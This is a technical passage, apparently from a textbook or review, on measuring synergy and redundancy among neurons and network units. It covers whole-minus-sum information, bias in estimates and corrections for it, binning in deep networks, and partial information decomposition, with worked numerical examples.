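Neuroscientists developed the comparison to find out whether nearby neurons carry redundant information. Gawne and Richmond (1993), in *How independent are the messages carried by adjacent inferior temporal cortical neurons?*, set out three possibilities for neurons in a small area of cortex: they could have identical characteristics and convey redundant information, respond differently to the same stimuli and convey independent information, or cooperate to encode more jointly than separately. They recorded from 28 pairs of neurons to find out which was correct. The three possibilities correspond to joint information that is less than, equal to and greater than the sum over units, although code (d) shows that equality need not mean independence.

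Brenner, Strong and colleagues, in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, applied the idea to the spikes of a single neuron. They recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive cell in the visual system of the blowfly, while a pattern of bars moved across a screen. The same ten-second sequence ran 350 times. From the repetitions they estimated r(t), the rate at which a given event, such as one spike or two spikes a few milliseconds apart, occurred at each moment of the sequence. The information carried by one event is the average over time of

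(r(t)/r̄) log₂ (r(t)/r̄)

where r̄ is the average rate. An event with a constant rate carries no information. An event that occurs only during a tenth of the sequence, at ten times its average rate, carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

A single H1 spike carried 1.53 bits. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would have carried 56 bits per second, but the whole spike train carried 75 bits per second. Much of the extra information came from spikes that were close together. Two spikes in rapid succession carried up to about 130% more information than the sum of what each carried alone, while pairs at intermediate separations carried 10 to 20% less. Spikes more than 30 to 40 milliseconds apart contributed independently.

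Brenner and colleagues traced the surplus to the same two terms as in the derivation. Close pairs were rare, but when one occurred, its timing followed the stimulus precisely. Both spikes shifted together from one repetition to the next, so the variance of the interval between them was less than a quarter of the combined variance of their arrival times. *A unified approach to the study of temporal, correlational and rate coding* points out that the information from an isolated event differs from that event's contribution to the information in the whole spike train. The 130% is therefore the surplus for close pairs treated as symbols, not for two on/off variables as in the table.

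*Synergy and Redundancy among Brain Cells of Behaving Monkeys*, by Gat and Tishby, applied the measure to pairs of neurons instead of pairs of spikes. Monkeys had to remember the location of a light and touch it after a delay of 1 to 32 seconds. The task variable was the mode of the task, which alternated between "Go" and "No-Go". Gat and Tishby estimated the information from how often a statistical model identified the mode correctly from the neurons' firing rates. In their clearest case by accuracy, two neurons in the frontal cortex carried 0.201 and 0.118 bits separately and 0.497 bits together, 56% more than the sum. The model identified the mode correctly in about 74% of trials with the first neuron, 70% with the second, and 88% with both.

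At least one pair had a significant surplus in 18 of 19 cortical recording sessions. No pair did in nine sessions from the striatum, a structure below the cortex. The task variable in those nine sessions was the period, before or after a reward. Most striatal values were close to zero. Gat and Tishby took this as a sign that these neurons fire independently once the period is fixed, but code (d) would also give values close to zero.

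The cortical result shows that synergistic pairs exist but not how common they are, since a session with several neurons contains many pairs and only one has to be synergistic for the session to count. Gat and Tishby also warn that their method yields lower bounds on information. If the bound is tighter for two neurons than for one, the joint information will appear to exceed the sum even when it does not. They thought their estimates understated synergy instead.

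### What a surplus says about correlation

Schneidman and colleagues distinguished three kinds of independence between neurons. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* applies this distinction to signals from the auditory system. Activity independence means that one neuron's response does not help predict the other's across all stimuli. Conditional independence means that one neuron's response does not help predict the other's once the stimulus is fixed. Information independence means that the whole-minus-sum difference is zero. The measures of activity and conditional independence are the two terms of the derivation, so any two of the three measures determine the third. The units in code (a) have only activity independence, those in code (d) have only information independence, and the two noisy animal units have only conditional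 independence.

In the early 2000s, neuroscientists disagreed about whether a surplus shows that correlations matter for decoding the neurons. A simple counterexample to the claim that it does has three equally frequent classes and two units, each with three activation levels. For cats, one unit is low and the other medium. For horses, one is medium and the other high, and for trucks, one is low and the other high. The two levels are assigned to the units at random. Each unit alone rules out one class and carries 0.585 bits. Together they identify the class and carry 1.585 bits, a surplus of 0.415 bits over the sum.

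Suppose a decoder uses the distribution of each unit's activations for each class but wrongly treats the units as independent within a class. It assigns some probability to cats producing two low or two medium activations, which never happens. For every pair of activations that does occur, it still assigns a nonzero probability to only one class, so it is always right. The surplus therefore shows that the units must be read together, but not that a decoder must take into account how they vary together within a class.

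Critics of the whole-minus-sum difference preferred to measure how much information a decoder loses by assuming independence. Defenders of the difference objected that this measure can exceed the total information present, and the critics replied that it is an upper limit on the true loss. The difference is still relevant to questions about where a network holds information, but it cannot replace a test of decoding.

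According to *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, the difference between joint information and the sum over units has usually been small across many brain areas, and joint information has more often been below the sum than above it. For example, *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues, 2005) found significant redundancy among the output cells of the salamander retina. But the difference is an average over all patterns of activity. *Synergy from Silence* examined specific patterns and found that simultaneous spikes tended to be redundant, while combinations of spikes and silence were mostly synergistic, so the two partly cancelled in the average.

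Neuroscientists still use the measure. *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* describes it as a way to identify synergistic and redundant pairs of neurons. However, a surplus or deficit does not reveal how the neurons are connected. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* explains that two neurons may be redundant because they excite each other or because both respond to another variable. Likewise, synergy can come from mutual inhibition or dissimilar tuning.

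### How information grows with the number of neurons

A related test adds neurons one at a time and plots the joint information. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* gives the usual interpretation, which is that slower-than-linear growth indicates redundancy, linear growth indicates independence, and faster-than-linear growth indicates synergy. In its recordings from the part of the thalamus that receives signals from the whiskers, growth was close to linear and the joint information stayed close to the sum over neurons. The study concluded that the neurons encode information independently. However, the test measures the whole-minus-sum difference for groups of increasing size, so synergy and redundancy could cancel here too.

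Page's simulation, described earlier, produced nearly linear growth from a local code. Samengo and Treves (2001), in *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, derived why this happens. For N perfect detectors, each for a different one of p equally frequent stimuli, the joint information is

I(N) = (N/p) log₂ p + ((p − N)/p) log₂ (p/(p − N))

The first term covers the stimuli that activate a detector, and the second covers the rest, for which the silence of all N detectors still rules out N stimuli. With 32 stimuli, one detector carries 0.20 bits, five carry 0.99 and ten carry 1.93, so the information grows almost in proportion to the number of detectors. Growth slows noticeably only with more detectors, and 31 reach the maximum of 5 bits. The thirty-second adds nothing, because the silence of all the others already identifies its stimulus.

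The slope is more informative than the shape. In a fully distributed code of on/off units, each of the first units adds nearly 1 bit, however many stimuli there are. In the local code, the contribution of one unit falls from 0.20 bits with 32 stimuli to 0.12 with 64. An experimenter could therefore enlarge the set of stimuli and see whether the slope falls. Even this does not isolate local codes. Samengo and Treves also worked out the slope for a sparse distributed code, in which each unit is on for a small fraction q of stimuli chosen at random. For large p, it is

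q (1 + ln p) / ln 2 bits per unit

The local code has the same slope with q = 1/p. The slope measures how rarely units respond, not whether each stimulus has its own unit.

Every such curve must also level off, since joint information cannot exceed the entropy of the task variable. In Gawne and Richmond's model of this process, as Samengo and Treves describe it, each neuron carries the same information I(1), and a fixed fraction y of it overlaps with any other neuron's. The total then approaches I(1)/y. Later researchers set y to I(1)/log₂ p, the overlap expected if neurons share information at random, which gives

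I(N) = log₂ p · [1 − (1 − y)^N]

With 20 stimuli and y = 0.1, each neuron carries 0.43 bits. Ten neurons together carry 2.81 bits, which is 1.5 bits less than the sum of their individual information, 4.32 bits.

The sum over units can exceed the entropy of the classes, which is the upper limit on the joint information. This matters for artificial networks with wide layers. Suppose each of 100 hidden units carries 0.1 bits about ten equally frequent classes. The sum is 10 bits, but the joint information can be at most 3.32 bits, so the joint information minus the sum is −6.68 bits or lower, however the units encode the classes. When the joint information in a whole layer is less than the sum, the reason may be only that the layer has many units.

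### The difference as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas use a form of the difference to test claims that a system is more than the sum of its parts. They propose that a system counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. One of their tests concerns a signal V that summarises the whole system, such as the total of all the units' activations. It compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the individual parts do:

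Ψ = I(V_t;V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ I(X_{k,t};V_{t+ℓ})

Here X_{k,t} is the state of part k at time t, and ℓ is the delay. The future value of V replaces the task variable, and the first term contains the present value of V instead of the joint state of all the parts. Since V is computed from the parts, it can carry no more information than they do. Ψ is therefore never larger than the whole-minus-sum difference for the same target, and if Ψ is positive, there must be synergy.

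Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. When V was the group's error, the criterion was significantly above zero after a correction for bias. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group succeeded, but their interaction did.

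Ψ can be positive even when the parts are simply added together. Suppose that V is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed quantities with equal variance, and that its present and next values have a correlation of 0.95. V then carries about 1.68 bits about its own future, while each part carries about 0.07 bits about V's future, so Ψ is about 1 bit. This synergy comes from addition alone, because each part is a small share of the total and the other nine obscure its contribution.

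Riedl and Rosas warn that redundancy across the parts lowers the score and can make it negative even when synergy is present. This can happen with just five on/off units. Units 1 and 2 change at random from step to step, but whether they match stays the same. Units 3, 4 and 5 all hold a copy of another fixed bit. V consists of these two fixed bits, each equally likely to take either value. V carries 2 bits about its own future, units 1 and 2 carry nothing individually, and units 3, 4 and 5 carry 1 bit each. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though one of V's two bits can be read only from units 1 and 2 together.

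## Estimation errors and deterministic networks

The surpluses and deficits in the previous section were calculated from known probabilities, but an experimenter has only counts. The standard plug-in estimate, also used in the search for detector units, treats the frequencies of binned activations as probabilities and is usually too high. The error grows with the number of activity states, so it inflates the joint information far more than the per-unit values, and noise alone can produce a surplus.

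### The bias of the plug-in estimate

Estimates of entropy from counts are too low on average. Two tosses of a fair coin show the same side half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and different sides the other half, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit. For a variable with K states, each occurring many times among N samples, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

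Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X has r activity states and Y has s classes, the pair has rs states, and its entropy has the largest shortfall. Since that entropy enters with a minus sign, the estimate of mutual information is too high by about

[(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that the remaining error shrinks faster than 1/N. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains the bias intuitively. In a finite sample, a unit's responses to different classes differ slightly by chance, and the estimate counts these differences as information. The paper's version of the formula counts only the states that can occur with each class. The upward bias affects noisy units and large groups. A perfect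 detector for one of ten classes has only one possible state per class, so its bias is slightly negative, at −1/(2N ln 2) bits.

### Ten units of pure noise

Suppose that ten on/off units switch at random, regardless of the picture, and that there are ten equally frequent classes and 100,000 samples. The true information is zero for every unit and for the group. The group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activity states, so the formula gives an inflation of 1,023 × 9 / (200,000 × 0.693), or about 0.066 bits. Each unit has only two states, so its inflation is 0.000065 bits, and the sum over ten units is inflated by 0.00065 bits. The experimenter would find a surplus of almost 0.066 bits in units that carry no information. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the error, because the joint estimate varies by only about 0.001 bits between samples of this size.

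With 1,000 samples the formula gives an inflation of 6.6 bits, which is impossible because the classes have an entropy of only 3.32 bits. The formula assumes that every combination of activity state and class occurs many times, but there are 10,240 combinations and only 1,000 samples. Only about 640 of the 1,024 activity states occur, and more than a third of the samples have a state that no other sample shares, which therefore seems to identify its class perfectly. The plug-in estimate of the joint information is about 2.6 bits on average, while the sum over units is only about 0.065 bits. Pure noise therefore produces a surplus of roughly 2.5 bits, three quarters of the largest value that any code could reach.

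In a similar test with random on/off units, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that the plug-in entropy estimated from 1,000 samples departs from the true value at about eight units. As more units are added, the estimate levels off at log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, which is its value when all the samples differ.

Ince and colleagues say that the critical ratio is the number of samples per class divided by the number of activity states. In their simulation with 256 states, the bias became negligible at a ratio of 32. By that standard, ten on/off units and ten classes require about 330,000 samples, and twenty units require more than 330 million. They also warn of a similar mistake in neuroscience. A code based on spike timing has many more possible responses than one based on spike count, so its estimated information is more inflated, and an experimenter may conclude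 that timing matters when it does not.

### Bias corrections

The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the expected bias from the plug-in estimate. It requires the number of possible states, which is rarely known. In the example with 1,000 samples of noise, counting only the states and combinations that occurred subtracts about 0.22 bits and still leaves an estimate of 2.4 bits of information. Counting every possible state subtracts 6.6 bits and gives an estimate of −4 bits.

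Panzeri and Treves developed a Bayesian procedure that estimates how many states can occur with each class, including states missing from the sample. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used their correction to study what language models encode about upcoming output, and also computed information with an estimator by Paninski. Extrapolation avoids counting states. It assumes that the plug-in estimate equals the true information plus a/N + b/N², recomputes the estimate on halves and quarters of the data, and fits the curve to find its value for unlimited data. Both methods need a sample in which every possible state occurs many times.

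Ince and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated spikes from eight neurons, and all of them generally improved on the plug-in estimate. The most practical combination added the Panzeri-Treves correction to an estimator that cancels much of the bias by shuffling responses within each stimulus. This combination was accurate with only about as many samples per stimulus as there were possible responses. However, the shuffling estimator works well only if the neurons are weakly correlated, whereas a large surplus requires strong dependence within classes.

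*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows that no correction can recover information missing from the sample. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes the same linear function for all inputs that switch on the same units. The study therefore used the pattern of on and off units, up to and including a given layer, as the activity state, which avoided the need to choose bins. Occupancy is the number of different patterns in the sample divided by the number of samples. In 19 combinations of data set, architecture and layer, occupancy was above 0.9, so nearly every input had its own pattern. In these cases, the Miller-Madow correction subtracted 5.4 bits on average and produced negative information estimates. Three newer corrections changed the estimate by less than 0.07 bits on average, leaving it near its maximum, the entropy of the classes. The newer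 corrections are more dangerous here because their errors are harder to notice than a negative value, which is obviously wrong.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the class labels, as in the permutation test described earlier, also measures the bias directly, because any information that remains is due to chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used this method to measure the information between the burst sizes of cells that fire in bursts and features of the surrounding brain rhythm. The researchers shuffled the burst sizes 100 times, took the average information across the shuffles as the bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its original value exceeded the highest shuffled one.

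Shuffling works well as a significance test even in small samples, because the original and shuffled values are computed with the same number of samples and the same bins. Ince and colleagues recommend uncorrected plug-in values for such tests, since corrections add variance, making real effects harder to detect.

Subtracting the shuffled value can overcorrect the estimate. Suppose the ten units in the 1,000-sample example are informative, and each of the 1,024 activity states occurs with only one class. The plug-in estimate is then the full 3.32 bits, which is correct, but the shuffled labels still give 2.6 bits, so subtraction leaves only 0.7 bits. This happens because informative units restrict which states occur with each class, and shuffling removes that restriction, which increases the bias. In simulated neurons, *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal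 activity* found that the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.26 bits per spike on average, while subtracting the shuffled value made it too low by 0.21. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left it too high by 0.18. Improved versions of the two methods reduced the average error to about 0.05 bits per spike.

To check a surplus, it is better to shuffle each unit's activations separately among the pictures of the same class than to shuffle the labels. Shuffling the labels only tests whether the units carry any information, and units that carry a lot can still have a false surplus. Shuffling within classes keeps each unit's information exactly the same but makes the units independent within classes, so by the derivation in the previous section they cannot have a true surplus. Any surplus in the shuffled data therefore comes from the sample size, and only a clearly larger surplus in the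 original data is evidence of synergy.

Another control is to permute the labels before training. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, the activity patterns of a wide network trained on permuted labels from seven classes still carried 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits about the true class, although the network named the true class only 15.9% of the time. Nearby points usually belonged to the same class, so any fine enough division of the input space was informative about class. In a narrow network, permuting the labels reduced the information from 1.95 to 1.41 bits. Most of the information in these patterns therefore did not depend on the networks learning the classes.

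### Nearest neighbours

Binning discards the differences between activations in the same bin. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins by working with the distances between samples. For each sample, their method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their differences in X and in Y. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate is

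I(X;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average over samples, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If X and Y are strongly related, samples that are close in X are also close in Y, so the counts stay low and the estimate is high. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, for example, counts of 30 in both variables give 0.99 nats, or 1.43 bits.

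In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the average error vanished for independent variables, whatever the distribution. They conjectured that this always holds but had no proof. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. Convergence can be very slow because, according to Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

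Rectified linear units cause a further difficulty because they output exactly zero for many inputs. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) explains that identical values make some neighbour distances zero, which can badly bias the estimate unless the researcher adds a little noise or transforms the data. The method also needs a variant for class labels, which have no distances between them. When *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* applied such a variant to one synthetic data set, the estimates for 23 of 30 networks were within 0.02 bits of the maximum, while estimates from activity patterns ranged from 1.78 to 2.63 bits. Part of this gap may be real, since graded activations can carry more information than on/off patterns.

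### Decoders and lower bounds

A decoder is a program trained to predict the class from the units' activations. Its prediction is computed from these activations, so by the data processing inequality the information between predicted and true class cannot exceed the joint information. With ten classes, the table of predicted against true classes has 100 cells, however many units the decoder uses. With 1,000 test samples, the information estimated from this table has a bias of at most about 0.06 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for the direct estimate from ten noise units. The test samples must not be used in training the decoder, because it could memorise them.

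How tight the bound is depends on the decoder. For example, a decoder that only adds up weighted activations will miss the synergy of the small and mixed units. Gat and Tishby's warning also applies, because the whole-minus-sum difference subtracts the parts' lower bounds from the whole's. A decoder can therefore create a false surplus or hide a real one.

Other lower bounds come from networks trained to produce them. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) describes the principle that if two variables share much information, a classifier can tell real pairs from shuffled ones. For any scoring function f, the average of f over real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, is at most the mutual information. Training adjusts f to raise this bound.

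McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that no such method can guarantee a large value. The average of e^f may depend almost entirely on rare pairs with very high scores. A pair that occurs with probability 1/N is absent from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time, so a bound that is to hold with high confidence has to allow for it, which limits the bound to ln N. Their main theorem covers every possible method. If a method returns a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 99% for every distribution, then with a probability of at least 96% its output from N ≥ 50 samples will be no more than

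2 ln N + 5 nats

For 1,000 samples this is 27 bits, and for 100,000 it is 40 bits. Information about ten classes cannot exceed 3.32 bits, so the theorem does not prevent useful bounds on it. The theorem matters when the variable carries much more information than a class label, such as the whole input picture or the state of another layer.

McAllester and Stratos suggested estimating two entropies instead, that of the responses overall and that of the responses to each stimulus, each with its own trained model. An imperfect model overestimates both, so their difference can be too high or too low. In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026) trained only the model of responses to a given stimulus and averaged it over the known stimuli to obtain the overall distribution. They proved that this method overestimates the entropy of the responses to each stimulus by at least as much as the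 overall entropy, so the difference is again guaranteed to be a lower bound. In their simulations, the separately trained models gave estimates that were too high, whereas the bounds based on shuffled pairs were far too low.

They applied their method to 50 neurons from a salamander's retina and estimated a joint information rate well below the sum of the single-neuron rates, a difference they attribute to redundancy. This comparison is also between lower bounds, so a poorly fitted joint model would exaggerate the difference. The fit appears to have been good, since the joint model's predictions correlated with the recordings on average 95% as strongly as repeated recordings correlated with each other.

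### Populations of thousands of neurons

For very large groups, researchers have to assume something about how the units vary together. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated joint information for up to 11,523 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They assumed that the neurons respond independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. For ten on/off units and ten classes, this assumption reduces the number of probabilities in the model from 10,240, one for each combination of response pattern and class, to 100, one for each unit and class. They then generated artificial responses from the fitted model and averaged log₂ [p(x|y)/p(x)] over them.

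The finite-data bias of this method scales as K(n + 1)/(2N) for n neurons, K stimuli and N samples, so it grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of neurons. To remove it, Li and colleagues repeated the estimate on different fractions f of the data and extrapolated the results linearly in 1/f to 1/f = 0, the limit of unlimited data. The corrections were small. With 32 natural images as stimuli, 71 neurons halved the uncertainty about the image, and 513 brought the information to within 1% of the 5-bit maximum.

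Units that are independent within classes cannot have a surplus, so the method cannot detect one, however synergistic the real population is. Li and colleagues found that the correlations predicted by the model matched those in the recordings well for simple gratings in the visual cortex, less well for natural images, and poorly for the retina. They name models with shared variability as the next step.

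### Infinite or constant information

A second problem would remain even with unlimited data. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same activations. If the activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, even slightly different pictures will usually produce different values.

If the 400 test pictures of the small classifier are treated as the entire population, a hidden unit that gives every picture a different value, even in the tenth decimal place, identifies the picture and therefore its class. Every such unit carries the full 2 bits about class, whatever it responds to. Ranking these units would be meaningless, and eight of them would have a whole-minus-sum difference of 2 − 16 = −14 bits both before and after training. If the pictures instead come from a continuous range, one unit will give the same value to many of them, and its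 information about class can take a meaningful intermediate value. But a layer that preserves the distinctions between pictures still keeps all the information about class, and the layer's information about the picture itself is infinite.

Binning makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary, but the variation then depends on the bins. In the shared-bit code (d) from the previous section, each of the two units has four activation levels. With four bins, the difference is zero, which indicates neither redundancy nor synergy. With two bins, one for the lower two levels and one for the upper two, the difference depends on which bit determines the half a unit's level falls in. If kind determines the half, both binned units carry information only about kind, and the difference is −1 bit, which indicates redundancy. If the other bit determines it, size can be recovered only from the two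 units together, and the difference is +1 bit, which indicates synergy.

This problem was central to a dispute over *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby binned each layer's activations and tracked the layer's information about the input and about the class during training. They reported that networks first gain information about the class and then discard information about the input for most of training, and they linked this compression to the networks' ability to handle new data. Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim and found that the compression depended largely on the activation function. It appeared with functions that level off at both ends but generally not with rectified linear units.

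Binning can produce compression. Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation lies between −1 and 1 and that the activations for 1,000 pictures are spread evenly over 30 bins. The binned activation then carries log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits about the picture. As training increases the weights, the activations move towards the two extremes, until half are in the lowest bin and half in the highest. The binned activation now carries 1 bit. The exact activations still differ from picture to picture, so they carry log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits, throughout training.

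*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports that Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true information in these networks is either infinite or constant, so the binned values were not estimates of it. At best, they measure geometric clustering, or how closely the activations for different inputs bunch together. Clustering is a real property of a layer and may well be useful, but a layer can cluster its activations without losing any information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that binning is still common.

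### Noise and quantisation inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit. The noise blurs small differences between activations, so a layer can lose information when its activations cluster. The noise has to be part of the network during training as well as measurement. Otherwise the later layers receive the exact values, and the noise is just another choice by the experimenter, like bin width. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) used noisy networks for this reason to study models that an attacker has tampered with during training. The results hold for the noisy network at the chosen noise level, and estimating the information in a wide layer is as difficult as before.

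Ehrlich and colleagues instead restricted every unit they analysed to four or eight output levels, during both training and analysis, in networks that classified digits and photographs. The next layer receives only these levels, so they are the unit's entire output, not a summary made afterwards. The mutual information is therefore well defined, and the data processing inequality holds from layer to layer. They also treated the training set as the whole population, which removes sampling error but limits the results to those pictures. Quantisation does not solve the sampling problem for new pictures, because five units with eight levels each have 32,768 possible states, far too many for a test set of 10,000.

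### Reporting the estimates

To check a claimed surplus, a reader needs to know the number and position of the bins, and whether the network itself used those levels or the researchers introduced them afterwards. If the researchers introduced them, results for several choices of bins show whether the sign of the difference depends on the choice. The reader also needs to know how many samples each class has and how many distinct activity states occur among them. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* recommends publishing the occupancy and the share of states that occur only once with every estimate.

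Researchers should report the uncorrected values alongside the corrected ones, name the correction, and explain how they counted possible states. They should compute the shuffled baseline for the joint information and the whole-minus-sum difference as well as for single units, since a baseline for single units alone would miss nearly all of the bias. Readers can then settle some cases with simple arithmetic. For ten on/off units, ten classes and 100,000 samples, for example, the formula gives an expected bias of up to 0.066 bits, so an uncorrected surplus of 0.05 bits is no evidence of synergy.

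## Separating synergy from redundancy by partial information decomposition

Even with unlimited data, the whole-minus-sum difference measures only synergy minus redundancy. Partial information decomposition (PID) aims to measure the two separately. Williams and Beer developed it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) as an alternative to interaction information, which is hard to interpret when negative.

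For two units, the mutual informations give only three equations for the four unknowns Red, Un₁, Un₂ and Syn, so the fourth equation has to come from a definition. Researchers usually define redundancy, and the other parts follow by subtraction:

Un₁ = I(X₁;Y) − Red

Un₂ = I(X₂;Y) − Red

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − Un₁ − Un₂ − Red

### The minimum rule

The simplest definition is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets the redundancy equal to the information in the less informative unit:

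Red = min[ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) ]

If no part can be negative, two units cannot share more information than either carries. The rule assumes they always share as much as this limit allows.

In the exclusive-or code, the small and mixed units each carry 0 bits about kind (animal or vehicle) and together carry 1 bit. Their redundancy is min(0, 0) = 0, each unit's unique information is 0 − 0 = 0, and their synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Two identical animal units each carry 1 bit about kind and together still carry 1 bit. Their redundancy is min(1, 1) = 1 bit, each unit's unique information is 1 − 1 = 0, and their synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. As expected, the information is all synergy in the first pair and all redundancy in the second.

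The rule also gives the expected result for the shared-bit code (d), whose difference was zero. Each unit carries 1 bit about class and the two together carry 2 bits, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But the animal and small units carry the same amounts about class, separately and together, so the rule gives them the same redundancy and synergy, although one unit provides the kind and the other the size. Any definition based only on these three mutual informations will treat the two pairs alike.

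### Redundancy class by class

Williams and Beer's own measure uses more detail than the minimum rule. Their example corresponds to a network that sorts pictures into three equally frequent classes (cat, horse and truck) and has two perfect detectors, one for horses and one for trucks. Each unit carries 0.918 bits about class, and together they carry 1.585 bits. The minimum rule gives a redundancy of 0.918 bits and no unique information, even though the units detect different classes.

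Two units can carry the same amount of information on average while being informative about different classes. Williams and Beer therefore compare the units' specific information i(y), the quantity behind Kullback-Leibler selectivity, for each class separately. Their redundancy measure averages the lower of the two values:

I_min = Σ p(y) min[ i₁(y), i₂(y) ]

The horse unit provides 1.585 bits about horses, the truck unit provides 1.585 bits about trucks, and each provides 0.585 bits about each of the other two classes. The lower of the two units' values is 0.585 bits for every class, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each unit has 0.918 − 0.585 = 0.333 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergy. Williams and Beer attribute the synergy to the third class, because only the two units together always determine whether the picture shows a cat.

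The parts of this decomposition change when the task variable and a unit swap roles, whereas interaction information stays the same. For example, the horse and truck units have synergy about class, but class and the truck unit have no synergy about the horse unit, because class alone determines the horse unit's state.

### Rival definitions

I_min still gives the animal and small units 1 bit of redundancy, because each provides 1 bit about every class. It compares the amount of information the units provide about each class, but not whether that information is the same. To rule out such results, critics proposed the identity property, under which redundancy should equal the mutual information between the units when the task variable is the pair of their states. For independent units, such as the animal and small units, that redundancy should be zero.

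One measure with this property comes from decision theory. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, explain its reasoning. If one unit is never more useful than the other in any decision whose reward depends on the task variable, it has no unique information. The measure considers every joint distribution Q in which each unit keeps its own relation to the task variable, and takes the lowest conditional mutual information among them:

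Un₁ = min_Q I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂)

Unique information then depends only on how each unit relates to the task variable, and not on how the units vary together.

A fourth measure, called shared exclusions, asks what an observer would learn from a vague report that unit 1 is in its current state x₁, or unit 2 is in its current state x₂, or both. The redundancy is the average over all pictures of

log₂ [ p(y | x₁ or x₂) / p(y) ]

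This value can be negative. For a cat picture in the exclusive-or code, the report is that the small unit or the mixed unit is on. This is true of cats, bicycles and trucks, so the probability of an animal falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the picture shows one. The redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. In *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) call an observation misinformative when it lowers the probability of what actually occurred.

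The table gives the redundancy, the unique information of each unit and the synergy, in bits, for three pairs of units, with class as the task variable.

| Measure | Horse and truck units | Animal and small units | Shared-bit code (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0.918 / 0 / 0.667 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| I_min | 0.585 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Decision-theoretic | 0.252 / 0.667 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
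| Shared exclusions | 0.390 / 0.528 / 0.138 | 0.415 / 0.585 / 0.415 | 0.415 / 0.585 / 0.415 |

Within each column, synergy minus redundancy is the same for every measure, but everything else depends on the definition. The measures disagree about whether the horse and truck units are specialised: the minimum rule gives them no unique information, while the decision-theoretic measure gives 0.667 bits per unit. Only the decision-theoretic measure distinguishes the animal and small units from code (d), and PID was meant to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

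### Properties that no measure can combine

The decision-theoretic measure works for two units, but Rauh and colleagues proved that it cannot be extended to a full decomposition for three or more without negative parts. Their proof uses three units related like the animal, small and mixed units. Each carries 1 bit about class, and any two are independent and together identify the class. By the identity property, no two of these units share any information. However, each unit's bit is also available from the other two together, which makes three separate bits. Since the class has an entropy of only 2 bits, the remaining parts must add up to −1 bit.

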